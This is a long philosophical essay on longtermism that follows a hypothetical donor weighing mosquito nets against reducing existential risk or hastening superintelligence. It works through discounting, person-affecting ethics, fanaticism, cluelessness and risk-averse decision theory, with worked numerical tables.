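The strongest objection to discounting future lives is that even a small rate makes people in the distant future count for almost nothing. A Roman official who discounted at 1% a year two thousand years ago would have let 440 million of us die to save one of his neighbours. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that discounting also treats people who are alive at the same time unequally. At 3% a year, the whole life of someone born 25 years after you counts less than half as much as yours.

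Lloyd is one of the few philosophers who defend discounting. He imagines a woman trapped in a bunker with two missiles, and she can disarm only one. The first will kill 5,000 people in one town in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 people in another town in 70 years. Many of the people he asked would disarm the first, which implies a discount rate of at least 0.26% a year. They may not have fully believed the story, since 70 years would normally give somebody time to evacuate the second town. But Lloyd is right that a weak imagination doesn't easily explain their answer, because the strangers in one town are no harder to picture than those in the other.

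Lloyd explains the intuition by what people can still influence. Someone alive five days from now can affect nearly everything you can affect today, while someone alive in 70 years can't affect the decades in between. He thinks sharing responsibility for the same events creates a special obligation, a little like friendship. This seems a weak reason to let an extra thousand people die. Lloyd also accepts that the obligation applies only between people capable of moral choice. Most of the children whom mosquito nets save are too young for that, so his explanation gives Ana no clear reason to prefer them.

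Lloyd rejects discounting future lives at a constant rate. At 1% a year, saving one person today would be better than saving a billion people 2,100 years from now, which he finds extremely implausible. He proposes that the weight of future lives falls at first and then levels off above zero. One objection is that people who discount this way will predictably change their minds. Offered a choice between saving one person in 100 years and two people in 150 years, they may prefer today to save the two, but switch to the one as the 100-year date approaches. Lloyd answers that ordinary loyalties also change predictably. A man might endow a museum for his wife, an archaeologist, while knowing that he will one day remarry and want to fund his second wife's cancer research.

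With a floor of this kind, the value of the future again grows with its length. If distant lives keep a five-hundredth of full weight, a billion-year future counts as much as two million years at full weight. Lloyd compares bed nets, which save one life for $3,500, with work against engineered pandemics, which on an optimistic estimate adds 500 future lives for the same money. The nets are better if the floor is clearly below one in 500, and he finds a floor that low plausible.

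Even a constant discount rate doesn't settle Ana's choice, because she still has to compare the discounted value of the future with the cost of protecting it. The table assumes a constant population of 8.2 billion, a catastrophe that would otherwise happen now, and nets that give a child 60 more years of life for $5,000.

| Pure time preference | Value of an endless, constant future | Most that a 0.01-point cut in extinction risk can cost and still match the nets |
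|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 33 years | $5 billion |
| 1% a year | 100 years | $9 billion |
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | $70 billion |

At the 2021 discussion's gut estimate of $1 billion, risk reduction would still do more good than bed nets at all three rates. At Lewis's estimate of $100 billion, nets would do more good at all three. Pure time preference therefore strengthens the case for saving lives now most when risk reduction is expensive. It also strengthens the case for hastening the singularity relative to reducing existential risk, though it removes nearly all the value of settling space a little sooner.

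### Does anyone lose if happy people never exist?

Most people think nobody loses anything when a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy. They see strong reasons to make existing people happy, but none to create more happy people. The person-affecting view applies this thought to humanity as a whole. In *Discussion Thread*, an EA Forum debate about extinction, one participant argued that existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing. He didn't want humanity to die out soon, but he hardly cared whether it ended in 500 years or 600, and he wouldn't consider it a great moral catastrophe if people gradually stopped having children.

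Parfit's non-identity problem is the best-known objection to the person-affecting view. Suppose a woman has a temporary illness. If she conceives now, her child will have a painful lifelong condition but a life worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who will be healthy. Most people think she should wait, yet if she doesn't, the child she has can't complain, because that child would otherwise never have existed. Large policies raise the same problem for whole populations. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of climate change, which will mostly harm people who are not yet born. Any serious climate policy also changes which people will be born, so a strict person-affecting view can hardly explain why governments should protect them.

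Supporters can answer with a wider version of the view. On this version, the sick child and the healthy one are compared as though they were the same person, so the woman should wait, but having no child still isn't bad. Ana can then care how good life will be for whoever lives in the year 3000 without caring whether anyone does. Greaves and MacAskill use this version to defend work on superintelligence. If a badly designed AI would rule over a vast population for ever, preventing that would improve lives that will exist either way. This defence doesn't apply if the AI would kill everyone and leave no conscious beings behind.

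A second objection, associated with the philosopher John Broome, is that neutrality about new people leads to a contradiction. A particular child might never exist, might have a fairly good life, or might have a wonderful one. If adding her makes no difference to the value of the world, then both worlds with her are exactly as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other, even though the wonderful life is plainly better for her.

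Supporters can avoid the contradiction by saying that a world with the child and a world without her can't be ranked, which is different from being equally good. But this makes many ordinary choices impossible to rank as well. Suppose a vaccine would spare a thousand people a mild illness and also lead to one extra birth. If the birth makes the two outcomes impossible to rank, we can no longer say that the vaccine makes the world better.

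Most people also think it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly throughout a short life. If creating a happy child is neutral, bad lives count against having children and good lives don't count in favour. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. The usual defence is that a miserable child will exist and have a complaint, while if a happy child is never conceived, there is no one to complain. This is coherent, but if one in every thousand future lives will be miserable and the other 999 count for nothing, every new generation makes things worse, and humanity should stop having children. Supporters might reply that happy lives can make up for miserable ones without being a reason to create people. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen also argues, in *Do Not Go Gentle*, that the asymmetry doesn't support the view that people should stop having children.

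Someone can reject the calculation that makes extinction astronomically bad and still think it is good to add happy people. Another participant in the debate mentioned the view that each additional happy life adds value, but less than the one before. Even on a strict person-affecting view, it counts that people alive now want humanity to continue, though the first participant replied that most people care little about anyone beyond their grandchildren.

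I find no version of the person-affecting view free of serious problems, though the same is true of its rivals.

On a wide version, Ana would choose between charity and work that improves the lives of future people. On a strict version, she would choose between charity and hastening superintelligence, if she expects it to cure ageing. She would also value safety for the sake of people already alive.

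### Would a long future be good?

Reducing the risk of extinction helps future people only if their lives would be worth living. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, first considers a future in which humanity spreads through space much as it is now. Most people seem content with their lives. But about 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where life is probably worse than not existing, and many wild animals die painfully soon after birth.

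In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, whether the future is good or bad depends on how much small animals count. It is good if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and bad if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An insect with a millionth as many neurons as a person counts as a millionth of a person under the first rule and a thousandth under the second, and there are at least 100 million insects and spiders for every human.

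They also argued more generally that the future is good in expectation. Future people, or whatever succeeds them, will have powerful tools to shape the world as they like. They will probably value some of the things we value, along with things we are indifferent to. They are very unlikely to value exactly the things we consider bad, so good things will often happen on purpose and bad things mostly by accident.

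The unintended harm could still be enormous. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves give the example of factory farms, which people built to get cheap meat and which made animals suffer as a side effect. They also doubt that humanity should survive just so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. The worst futures are mostly ones with cruel or indifferent rulers, who would decide badly.

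They added that whoever settled space instead of humans might do worse, and that efforts to prevent extinction also tend to promote peace and cooperation, which would improve the future if humanity survives. They concluded that reducing extinction risk is between neutral and extremely good on most views that judge actions by their consequences.

People with suffering-focused views think preventing misery matters much more than creating happiness. Suppose 99 of every 100 future lives are happy and one is miserable. If a miserable life counts 100 times as much as a happy one, the total value is negative, and a larger population makes it worse. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that someone with this view may not want humanity to settle space even if life there would be much better than life today. Some also fear futures with suffering on an astronomical scale, for example if people create conscious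 software and treat it as they now treat livestock.

Several readers who commented on *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* said that most suffering-focused writers don't want humanity to die out, even though their views may seem to imply that they should. Wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them. War and carelessly built AI could cause both extinction and terrible suffering, so people who want to reduce suffering also have reason to prevent them. Anyone who tried to cause extinction would also have to abandon the rules against violence and deceit that protect everyone.

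Ordinary doubt about whether the future will be good reduces its expected value much less than a settled focus on suffering does. If Ana thinks a billion-year future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, its expected value falls by four fifths, to the equivalent of 200 million good years. For it to fall to 100 years, the two probabilities would have to differ by only one in ten million. But Ana may have no idea what probability to give. One participant in the EA Forum debate gave that answer about the choice between preventing extinction and improving the future, and another called it the most honest answer.

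In that case Ana has a good reason to work on how future beings will live rather than on whether they will exist. Greaves and MacAskill note that guiding superintelligence would be worthwhile even if the future were bad on balance, because it could make a long-lasting civilisation less bad. Asteroid defence and hastening the singularity don't have this advantage.

### What do we owe to people near us?

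Parents may save their own child before two strangers, and many people believe they owe something extra to their fellow citizens. A similar duty might justify giving more weight to people near us in time. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen explores a version in which each generation is less closely related to us than the one before. The economist Nicholas Stern called this kind of argument the only ethical case for pure time preference that has "some traction".

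Parfit replied that a weaker relationship doesn't make it acceptable to inflict grave harm, since it would be wrong to poison strangers to benefit our cousins. He added that the weight we give our descendants should never fall below what we owe any stranger. Kinship is also an odd reason for Ana to buy mosquito nets, because the children who sleep under them are strangers to her, while people in the distant future may include her own descendants.

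Need is a better reason to give future people little weight. A child who will catch malaria this season needs help now, and nobody can help her later. Ana might also feel that a life spent serving people thousands of years away, while ignoring those who suffer around her, would be cold and hardly feel like her own.

Greaves and MacAskill think that people can accept much of this and still have a duty to put the far future first. In their view, Ana should choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is comparatively small, and the option violates no serious moral rule. She may always save her own child and may never torture anyone for the sake of the future. But if she has already decided to give away $50,000, she loses little by giving it to one cause instead of another.

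Their figures show how much extra weight present people would need for saving lives now to come first. They estimate that $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025 lives, and that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. They admit that no hard evidence supports the AI safety estimate.

| Expected number of future lives | Value of $100 spent on AI safety, in lives | Extra weight at which nets do as much good |
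|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 100 | 4,000 times |
| 1 million trillion | 1 million | 40 million times |
| 1 trillion trillion | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times |

Even if Ana gave people alive today 1,000 times as much weight as future people, AI safety would come first in every row. The same figures are a problem for Lloyd, whose floor would have to be below one in 4,000 for nets to come first in the first row and below one in 40 million in the second. But all three rows are calculated by counting an extra future life as equal to a saved one, which someone with a person-affecting view would reject.

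In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen denies that high stakes create the duty Greaves and MacAskill describe. He argues that a future can be better without anyone being obliged to bring it about, and he supports this with the non-identity problem. If Ana changes the values of a superintelligence, different people will live under it than if she does nothing. So if she does nothing, the people who do live can't say she made their lives worse.

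Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism also conflicts with views on which small benefits to many people can't outweigh a large benefit to one. On the estimate above, Ana's $50,000 would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in two billion, so each future person gains almost nothing from it in expectation. A season of malaria medicine has about a one-in-500 chance of saving the child who gets it, which is four million times as large as that reduction in risk. Someone who compares the benefits to each person one at a time would help the child.

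Greaves and MacAskill reply that this way of thinking would excuse people from duties they clearly have. A British soldier in the Second World War hardly changed any one person's chances, and neither does a voter, yet some soldiers and voters clearly had a duty to act. They concede that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. This is a gap in their argument, although Ana won't be able to identify the children her nets save either.

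*In defense of stakes sensitivity* replies more simply that good people want to act well, not merely to do their duty. I think this is the most useful point for a donor. A special duty can make it permissible for Ana to help people in need now, but she may still ask which gift would do more good. If she believes she has a strict duty to help those people first, that duty favours charity over both reducing existential risk and hastening the singularity.

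### Do people undervalue the future by their own standards?

Many people who neglect the future have never decided that it matters less. Shane Frederick's 2003 survey, which Lloyd discusses, suggests that they may not have a settled view. When Frederick asked people to compare a death from pollution next year with one 100 years from now, 64% called them equally bad. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year.

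Both results have other explanations. Frederick worried that merely asking people how many later lives would be enough suggests to them that later lives should count for less. Some people may have doubted that a programme would save anyone a century from now. Lloyd adds that two deaths can be equally bad even if we have a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Still, people who give both answers have reason to ask which one they believe.

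People also respond weakly to scale. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Hardly anyone would say, on reflection, that saving another 198,000 birds is worth only $8. The study wasn't about future people, but someone who can't feel the difference between 2,000 birds and 200,000 probably can't feel the difference between a billion future lives and a trillion.

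Future people can't vote or pay for anything. Lloyd notes that politicians often plan no further than the next election, two to six years away. Some writers have argued that a democratic government should discount the future if its voters do, but this doesn't show that the voters are right, and the future people who would be harmed have no say. Their lack of a vote matters less for extinction than for slower harms, because extinction would also kill current voters.

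If Shulman and Thornley are right, the American government neglects extinction risk even by a standard that gives future generations no weight, so giving future people little weight can't justify its low spending on that risk.

Ana can check whether her low weight on future people is considered or mistaken by looking at what it implies. If she discounts at 1% a year, she should accept that the Roman official would have been right to sacrifice 440 million of us. If she won't accept that, she doesn't really believe in the discount. Her low weight is considered if she instead thinks it is neutral whether new people exist, knows about the non-identity problem, and accepts what her view implies about extinction. She can then reasonably buy nets rather than reduce existential risk or hasten the singularity, as long as nets would also do more for people now alive.

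Ana may still be uncertain. Suppose she is 99% confident in a 1% discount rate and gives a 1% chance to the view that all years count equally. If she averages the two, a billion-year future is worth about 10 million years, and nearly all of that comes from the view she thinks is probably wrong. Some philosophers reject this averaging because different moral theories may not measure value on a common scale. If Ana rejects it too, she can act on the view she finds most plausible. If she accepts it, giving future people a low weight justifies ignoring them only if she is almost completely sure that weight is right.

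## Should tiny chances of vast benefits guide a choice?

The case for reducing existential risk usually multiplies a small probability by a vast number of lives. Someone who gives future people the same moral weight as people alive today may still choose to buy mosquito nets, because they doubt either number or doubt that multiplying them is a sensible way to choose.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

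The Pascal's mugging that Karnofsky complained of in 2010 is a puzzle Yudkowsky posed in 2007. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value once the promise is worth more than a quadrillion wallets. Pascal can refuse on the grounds that larger promises are less likely to be kept, but only if his probability falls at least as fast as the promises grow.

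Philosophers call the willingness to take such bets fanaticism. On this view, for any certain good, however large, and any chance, however small, there is a prize big enough to make the chance of winning it better than the certain good. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives an example close to Ana's choice. A donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and save one life for certain, or fund research into running happy minds on an exotic form of matter in the very distant future. The research might make infinitely many happy lives possible, but the donation might have only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of achieving this. The research would still have the higher expected value even if the nets saved a billion people.

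That seems absurd, but refusing all such bets also has implausible consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

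There are only three ways to respond. You can accept the whole series, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). You can be timid, and at some point refuse a slightly lower probability no matter how much better the prize is. Or you can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timidity is harder to accept than it looks. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 people if it does. An engineer changes it so that it saves 10,000, except that in one out of every 100 cases where it works, it saves only 999. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Every change seemed an improvement, yet a timid person may have to say that the final machine is no better than the first.

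One way to be timid is to hold that value has a ceiling. The importance of helping people here could then depend on what happened in places we can't affect. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty can't be trivial just because things went very well in distant galaxies long ago. Another way to be timid is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. But an even chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different ways those years could go, each very unlikely. Someone who describes the outcomes in enough detail would therefore ignore them all.

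Wilkinson adds that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. That is a good reason not to rely on the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, although people who misjudge a 1% chance may still be right to ignore a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

Another problem with fanaticism is that it might not lead Ana to fund AI safety or pandemic research. As a fanatic, she would prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, so she would look for whatever offers the best chance of an infinite one. That might be a religion or a speculative theory in physics.

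Philosophers still disagree about fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind two of the main arguments for fanaticism conflict with it, though narrower versions of them support it. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends one of those arguments against Russell's objections. According to a *Summary* of his paper, Christian Tarsney argues that people who doubt fanaticism should take a middle position instead of rejecting it outright. On this middle position, some long shots and sure goods can't be ranked. If Ana held it, she could take the long shot or decline it without making a mistake.

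### Is existential risk a long shot?

Ana may not have to settle that dispute. Most estimates of the chance of catastrophe are not tiny. The median AI researcher puts it at 5% to 10% for AI alone. The chance that her own gift prevents a catastrophe is much smaller, but still far greater than one in 10¹⁰⁰.

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| A volunteer decides an American presidential election | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
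| $50,000 prevents extinction, if a 0.01-point reduction costs $1 billion | 1 in 200 million |
| The same, if the reduction costs $100 billion | 1 in 20 billion |

People confused these two chances in a well-known argument in 2015. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reproduces an extract from the journalist Dylan Matthews's Vox article about an effective altruism conference at Google. People told Matthews that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk beats fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. He replied that such probabilities are made up. Giving $1,000 to MIRI would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation if it lowered the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, but almost none if it lowered the risk by only about 10⁻⁶⁶, and he didn't believe anyone could tell which figure was right.

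The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that 10⁻⁶⁶, Matthews's lower figure for the chance that a donation helps prevent an AI disaster, isn't a believable probability. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado picks him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. That day's newspaper reports a tied election between Trump and Sanders, and the researcher has just won the lottery for the second time running. Alexander multiplied the probabilities of these events and got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's figure.

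In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Carey (2015) argued that being uncertain whether something will work isn't a reason to think it has almost no chance. In Carey's view, Matthews had given reasons to doubt that AI was dangerous or that safety research would help, but none that would push the chance of useful research below one in 100, let alone to 10⁻¹⁵. A reader countered, in Matthews's defence, that nobody could say how low the chance might reasonably be, and that the case for donating depended on its being above some level that the evidence couldn't establish.

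Alexander is right about the zeroes, but his argument doesn't show that a donation does good. To judge that, Ana needs to subtract the chance that her gift causes a catastrophe from the chance that it prevents one. Both chances could plausibly be about one in a billion, and the difference could still be close to zero or negative. The yearly chance of an asteroid strike, which Alexander also mentions, is a better example for his side, because astronomers can estimate it and finding an asteroid early is unlikely to make things worse.

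In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews said he had been wrong to dismiss AI in 2015. He now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy and takes surprising predictions about AI much more seriously. He changed his mind about the technology and the people who predicted it, but he didn't return to his argument about tiny probabilities.

A small chance can be worth taking even if we count only people alive today. If Ana's gift has one chance in 200 million of saving the 8.2 billion people now alive, it saves 41 lives in expectation, four times as many as her nets. But she will almost certainly achieve nothing, and she can't repeat the bet enough times for her results to approach that average. Wilkinson answers a similar worry by noting that many people make such choices, so some of them will succeed. If 200 million donors each had an independent chance of one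 in 200 million, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But the donors' chances aren't independent here, because if AI safety research can't work, all of them will fail.

### How much should a weak estimate count?

In 2011 Karnofsky criticized the large estimates people kept showing him. Before Ana looks at any calculation, she already has some idea of how much good a typical project does. On his account, she should combine this expectation, her prior, with the new estimate, and give the estimate less weight the less reliable it is.

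Suppose that her prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread (standard deviation) of s, and that she sees an estimate x with a typical error of e. Her adjusted estimate is

x × s²/(s² + e²).

If s is 1, an estimate of 1 with an error of 0.5 becomes 0.8. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 100 becomes about 0.1, or about an eighth of the first project's adjusted estimate.

The second result should make us suspicious. An estimate of 1,000 that is ten times its own error would normally be overwhelming evidence that the project is very good. Here it shrinks to almost nothing because a bell curve has thin tails, which give practically no probability to values far from the centre. With a spread of 1, a true value near 1,000 is so improbable that even an enormous error in the estimate is more likely.

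Suppose instead that Ana thinks one project in 1,000 is exceptional, and that the value of these exceptional projects has a spread of 1,000 rather than 1. The last column of the table shows how much this small change matters.

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted, single bell curve | Adjusted, if 1 in 1,000 projects is exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

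So Karnofsky's conclusion about precise estimates depends on the thin tails, but an unreliable estimate shrinks a great deal even without them. Published guesses at what it costs to lower extinction risk by 0.01 points differ by a factor of more than 20,000, so the last row is the closest to Ana's problem. In that row, the proven charity is still slightly better. But if one project in 100 is exceptional, the unreliable estimate shrinks only to 4.5, well above the charity's 0.8. Ana therefore has to judge how rare exceptional projects are, and she has little evidence because nobody has checked whether past attempts to reduce existential risk worked.

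### Does influence on the far future fade?

Later events may cancel the effect of Ana's gift. If she helps to prevent a pandemic that would have killed everyone, a nuclear war could still kill everyone a century later. A law she helps to pass might be repealed. Tarsney models this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, comparing $1 million spent on reducing existential risk with the same amount spent on proven charity.

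Suppose a gift raises the chance of humanity's survival by p, and each later year has a probability r of bringing an event that cancels the difference. After t years, about e^(−rt) of the effect remains. If humanity produces the same value, v, every year, the gift is worth about

p × v/r.

At a cancellation rate of 1% a year, the effect is worth p times 100 years of human life. How much longer the future lasts hardly matters.

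Tarsney used a very cautious p of about two in 100 trillion. With that value, if humanity stays on Earth at its present size, risk reduction does more good than charity only if r is below roughly one in 100 million a year. If humanity instead spreads through space at a steady speed, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, so the value of the gift is proportional to 1/r⁴ and r only has to be below roughly one in 10,000 a year.

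Nobody knows r, and uncertainty about it favours risk reduction. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 99% chance that r is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. If humanity stays at its present size, the effect lasts about 10,000 years on average, and 99% of that average comes from the one-in-a-million case. Tarsney concluded that longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value. But on some reasonable views of the world, most of that value comes from minuscule chances of an astronomical future, so someone who rejects fanaticism might prefer charity.

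The challenge is much weaker if money reduces risk more effectively than he assumed. If lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points costs $1 billion, $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten million. That is worth 820 years of life for each year the effect lasts. The same money spent on nets adds about 12,000 years of life, so the effect on extinction risk needs to last only about 15 years to match that. Ana has more reason to worry about p, which she can't measure, than about what might happen in a million years.

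### When nobody knows which effects are good

In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. If Ana helps an old man across the road, she slightly delays a few drivers, which may change when their children are conceived, and one of those children may become a tyrant. But she has no more reason to expect a tyrant if she helps him than if she leaves him on the kerb, so she can ignore the possibility.

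Complex cluelessness is more troubling. Ana has specific reasons to expect opposing long-run effects, but no good way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria may increase the population, or reduce it if parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. A larger population may produce more research or put more strain on the environment, and faster economic growth may make humanity safer or bring dangerous technology sooner. Being unable to compare these reasons doesn't mean that they cancel out.

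On the impersonal view, this undermines the case for nets at least as much as the case for risk reduction. Ana's $50,000 of nets adds about 600 years of life. If humanity would otherwise live for a billion years at its present size, an increase in existential risk of more than about one in 14 quadrillion would outweigh that benefit. No trial of mosquito nets could detect such an effect, so Ana can know that the nets save children without knowing whether they make the whole future better.

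Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* draws a more radical conclusion, that a donor may have no duty to prefer malaria nets even to a charity that grants wishes to sick children. Both charities have large, unpredictable effects on the future. Mogensen supposes that a reasonable donor therefore has a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and is required to prefer one charity only if it does better across the entire range. Granting wishes does more good under some of the probabilities she considers reasonable.

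Risk reduction has an advantage here because the people who do it are at least trying to improve the long-run effects. The advantage is greatest for work that could hardly backfire, such as searching for dangerous asteroids. But even defences can be misused. Carl Sagan warned that technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. AI safety research is more doubtful, because it may also speed up AI. Greaves has said that cluelessness inclines her towards work aimed at the long-run future. That makes sense for someone who thinks careful study can reduce the uncertainty, but if the arguments keep reversing, as Bostrom found with nanotechnology, more study may not help.

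Ana could also set aside effects that nobody can foresee and act on the rest, which would favour nets. Someone who counts only people now alive has an easier decision, because most of the distant effects no longer matter. Cluelessness is therefore a reason to choose nets only for someone who already has grounds for ignoring the far future or effects she can't predict, and it isn't a special weakness of risk reduction.

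### If caution seems to favour extinction

Most people would accept a guaranteed payoff somewhat smaller than a gamble's expected value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that if morality allows or requires such caution, longtermists' own assumptions can favor hastening extinction. He presents this as a challenge to longtermists rather than as advice. He is agnostic about the conclusion and expects many readers to take it as proof that one of the assumptions is wrong.

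He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which cautious people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An ordinary expected-value calculation weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak's theory starts instead with the probability of doing at least as well as that outcome, and transforms it with a function R. A moderately cautious person might have R(p) = p^1.5. She would then value an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird as much as seeing about 35 for certain, because 0.5^1.5 is about 0.35.

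Pettigrew's model has four possible futures. Each unit of value is a year of extremely happy life.

| Future | Value | Probability without any donation |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| A mediocre or shorter future | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| A billion years of misery | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, which makes each of the other futures proportionally more likely. By expected value, this is worth about a billion years of very happy life. But the cautious person gives the happy future a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million, roughly five times as much, even though the happy future is 100 times as likely. She therefore prefers doing nothing to donating, and would prefer even more to give to a hypothetical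 charity that would painlessly end humanity.

Pettigrew also argues that this might apply to people who aren't cautious. He imagines that the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to cross a dangerous section. If she falls, she will drag everyone down. Five of the climbers would take the risk and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because anyone who might seriously harm others should give extra weight to those who are more cautious. Most people are cautious, so even a bold donor might have to choose as they would.

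This is a strange way to represent caution. Most cautious people would be horrified by a proposal to end humanity in order to avoid a one-in-ten-million chance of a miserable future, especially if a wonderful future were 100 times as likely. They would also object to anyone making that choice for them. If Buchak's theory is meant to capture ordinary caution, this result counts against using it here, even if Pettigrew can reply that expected value leads to strange choices too.

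The result also depends on the chance of the miserable future, which nobody can check. Pettigrew's model assumes one in ten million. By his formula, the same cautious person would rather prevent extinction if the chance were below about one in 24 million, and someone whose function is p² would do so if it were below about one in 100 million. He accepts that the ranking can also reverse if art, science and other achievements make the happy future several times better than its pleasures alone would. Most of the model's other figures affect the result much less.

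A cautious donor can also avoid the dilemma by working to make the worst futures less likely without ending humanity. Pettigrew finds that a moderately cautious person prefers the charity that protects humanity if enough of the money goes to improving the future. For more cautious people, much more of the effort has to go to improving it. His argument therefore supports working against permanent tyranny or mass suffering more than it supports giving up on the future, and it gives Ana no reason to help end humanity.

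If Ana is instead cautious about whether she makes a difference, then under the same function one chance in 200 million of saving 8.2 billion people is worth only about 0.003 lives, compared with ten for the nets. But if she is cautious about what happens to the world, and extinction is the worst outcome she fears, preventing it is worth about 50% more than in an ordinary expected-value calculation. Caution about making a difference is understandable, but it puts her wish to have helped ahead of how many people live, so a donor who wants to do as much good as she can should be wary of it.

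### The same doubts about speed

Hastening superintelligence is no safer a bet than reducing existential risk. Suppose Ana's $50,000 would bring superintelligence forward by two seconds. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, two seconds are worth more than 20 trillion possible lives, so even a one-in-a-billion chance that his picture of the future is right would seem to justify as much effort as saving 20,000 lives. But a donor who accepts that arithmetic must also apply it to the chance that her donation increases existential risk. If the future would last a billion years, an added risk of about one in 16 quadrillion cancels the benefit of arriving two seconds sooner, and she can't rule out an effect that small. So if she lets tiny chances of vast benefits guide her, she has a reason to care about the risk, and the timing hardly matters.

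If only people now alive count, money spent on hastening the singularity at average effectiveness already saves fewer than half as many people as the same money spent on nets, and Karnofsky's adjustment would lower the estimate for hastening further. Ana would need good evidence that a particular project is unusually effective to rank it above nets, because the adjustment lowers an estimate more when the evidence for it is weaker.

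The benefit of speed also tends to fade sooner than the benefit of preventing extinction, which lasts as long as humanity survives. A head start mostly stops mattering once a rival would have caught up. Launching first could have lasting effects if it decides who controls the technology, but a donor can't count those effects as a benefit of speed without knowing whether they would be good or bad.

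Progress may also be uneven, so that instead of certainly bringing the launch forward by two seconds, the gift has about one chance in 43,000 of bringing it forward by a day. The expected number of lives saved is still about four, but a donor who is moderately cautious about making a difference would value that chance at only about 0.02 lives. A donor who is cautious about how the world turns out would worry more that haste makes the worst outcomes more likely, unless she thinks superintelligence is humanity's best protection against them.

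Cluelessness is the most serious of these problems for efforts to hasten the singularity. A donor to asteroid detection has good reason to expect her gift to lower existential risk, even if she can't say by how much. A donor to faster AI has to weigh the dangers that superintelligence might end against those it might create, and the answer can depend on the background risk, the pace of safety research and the behaviour of rivals. Until she has a view on those questions, she can't say whether her gift makes the long-run future better or worse.
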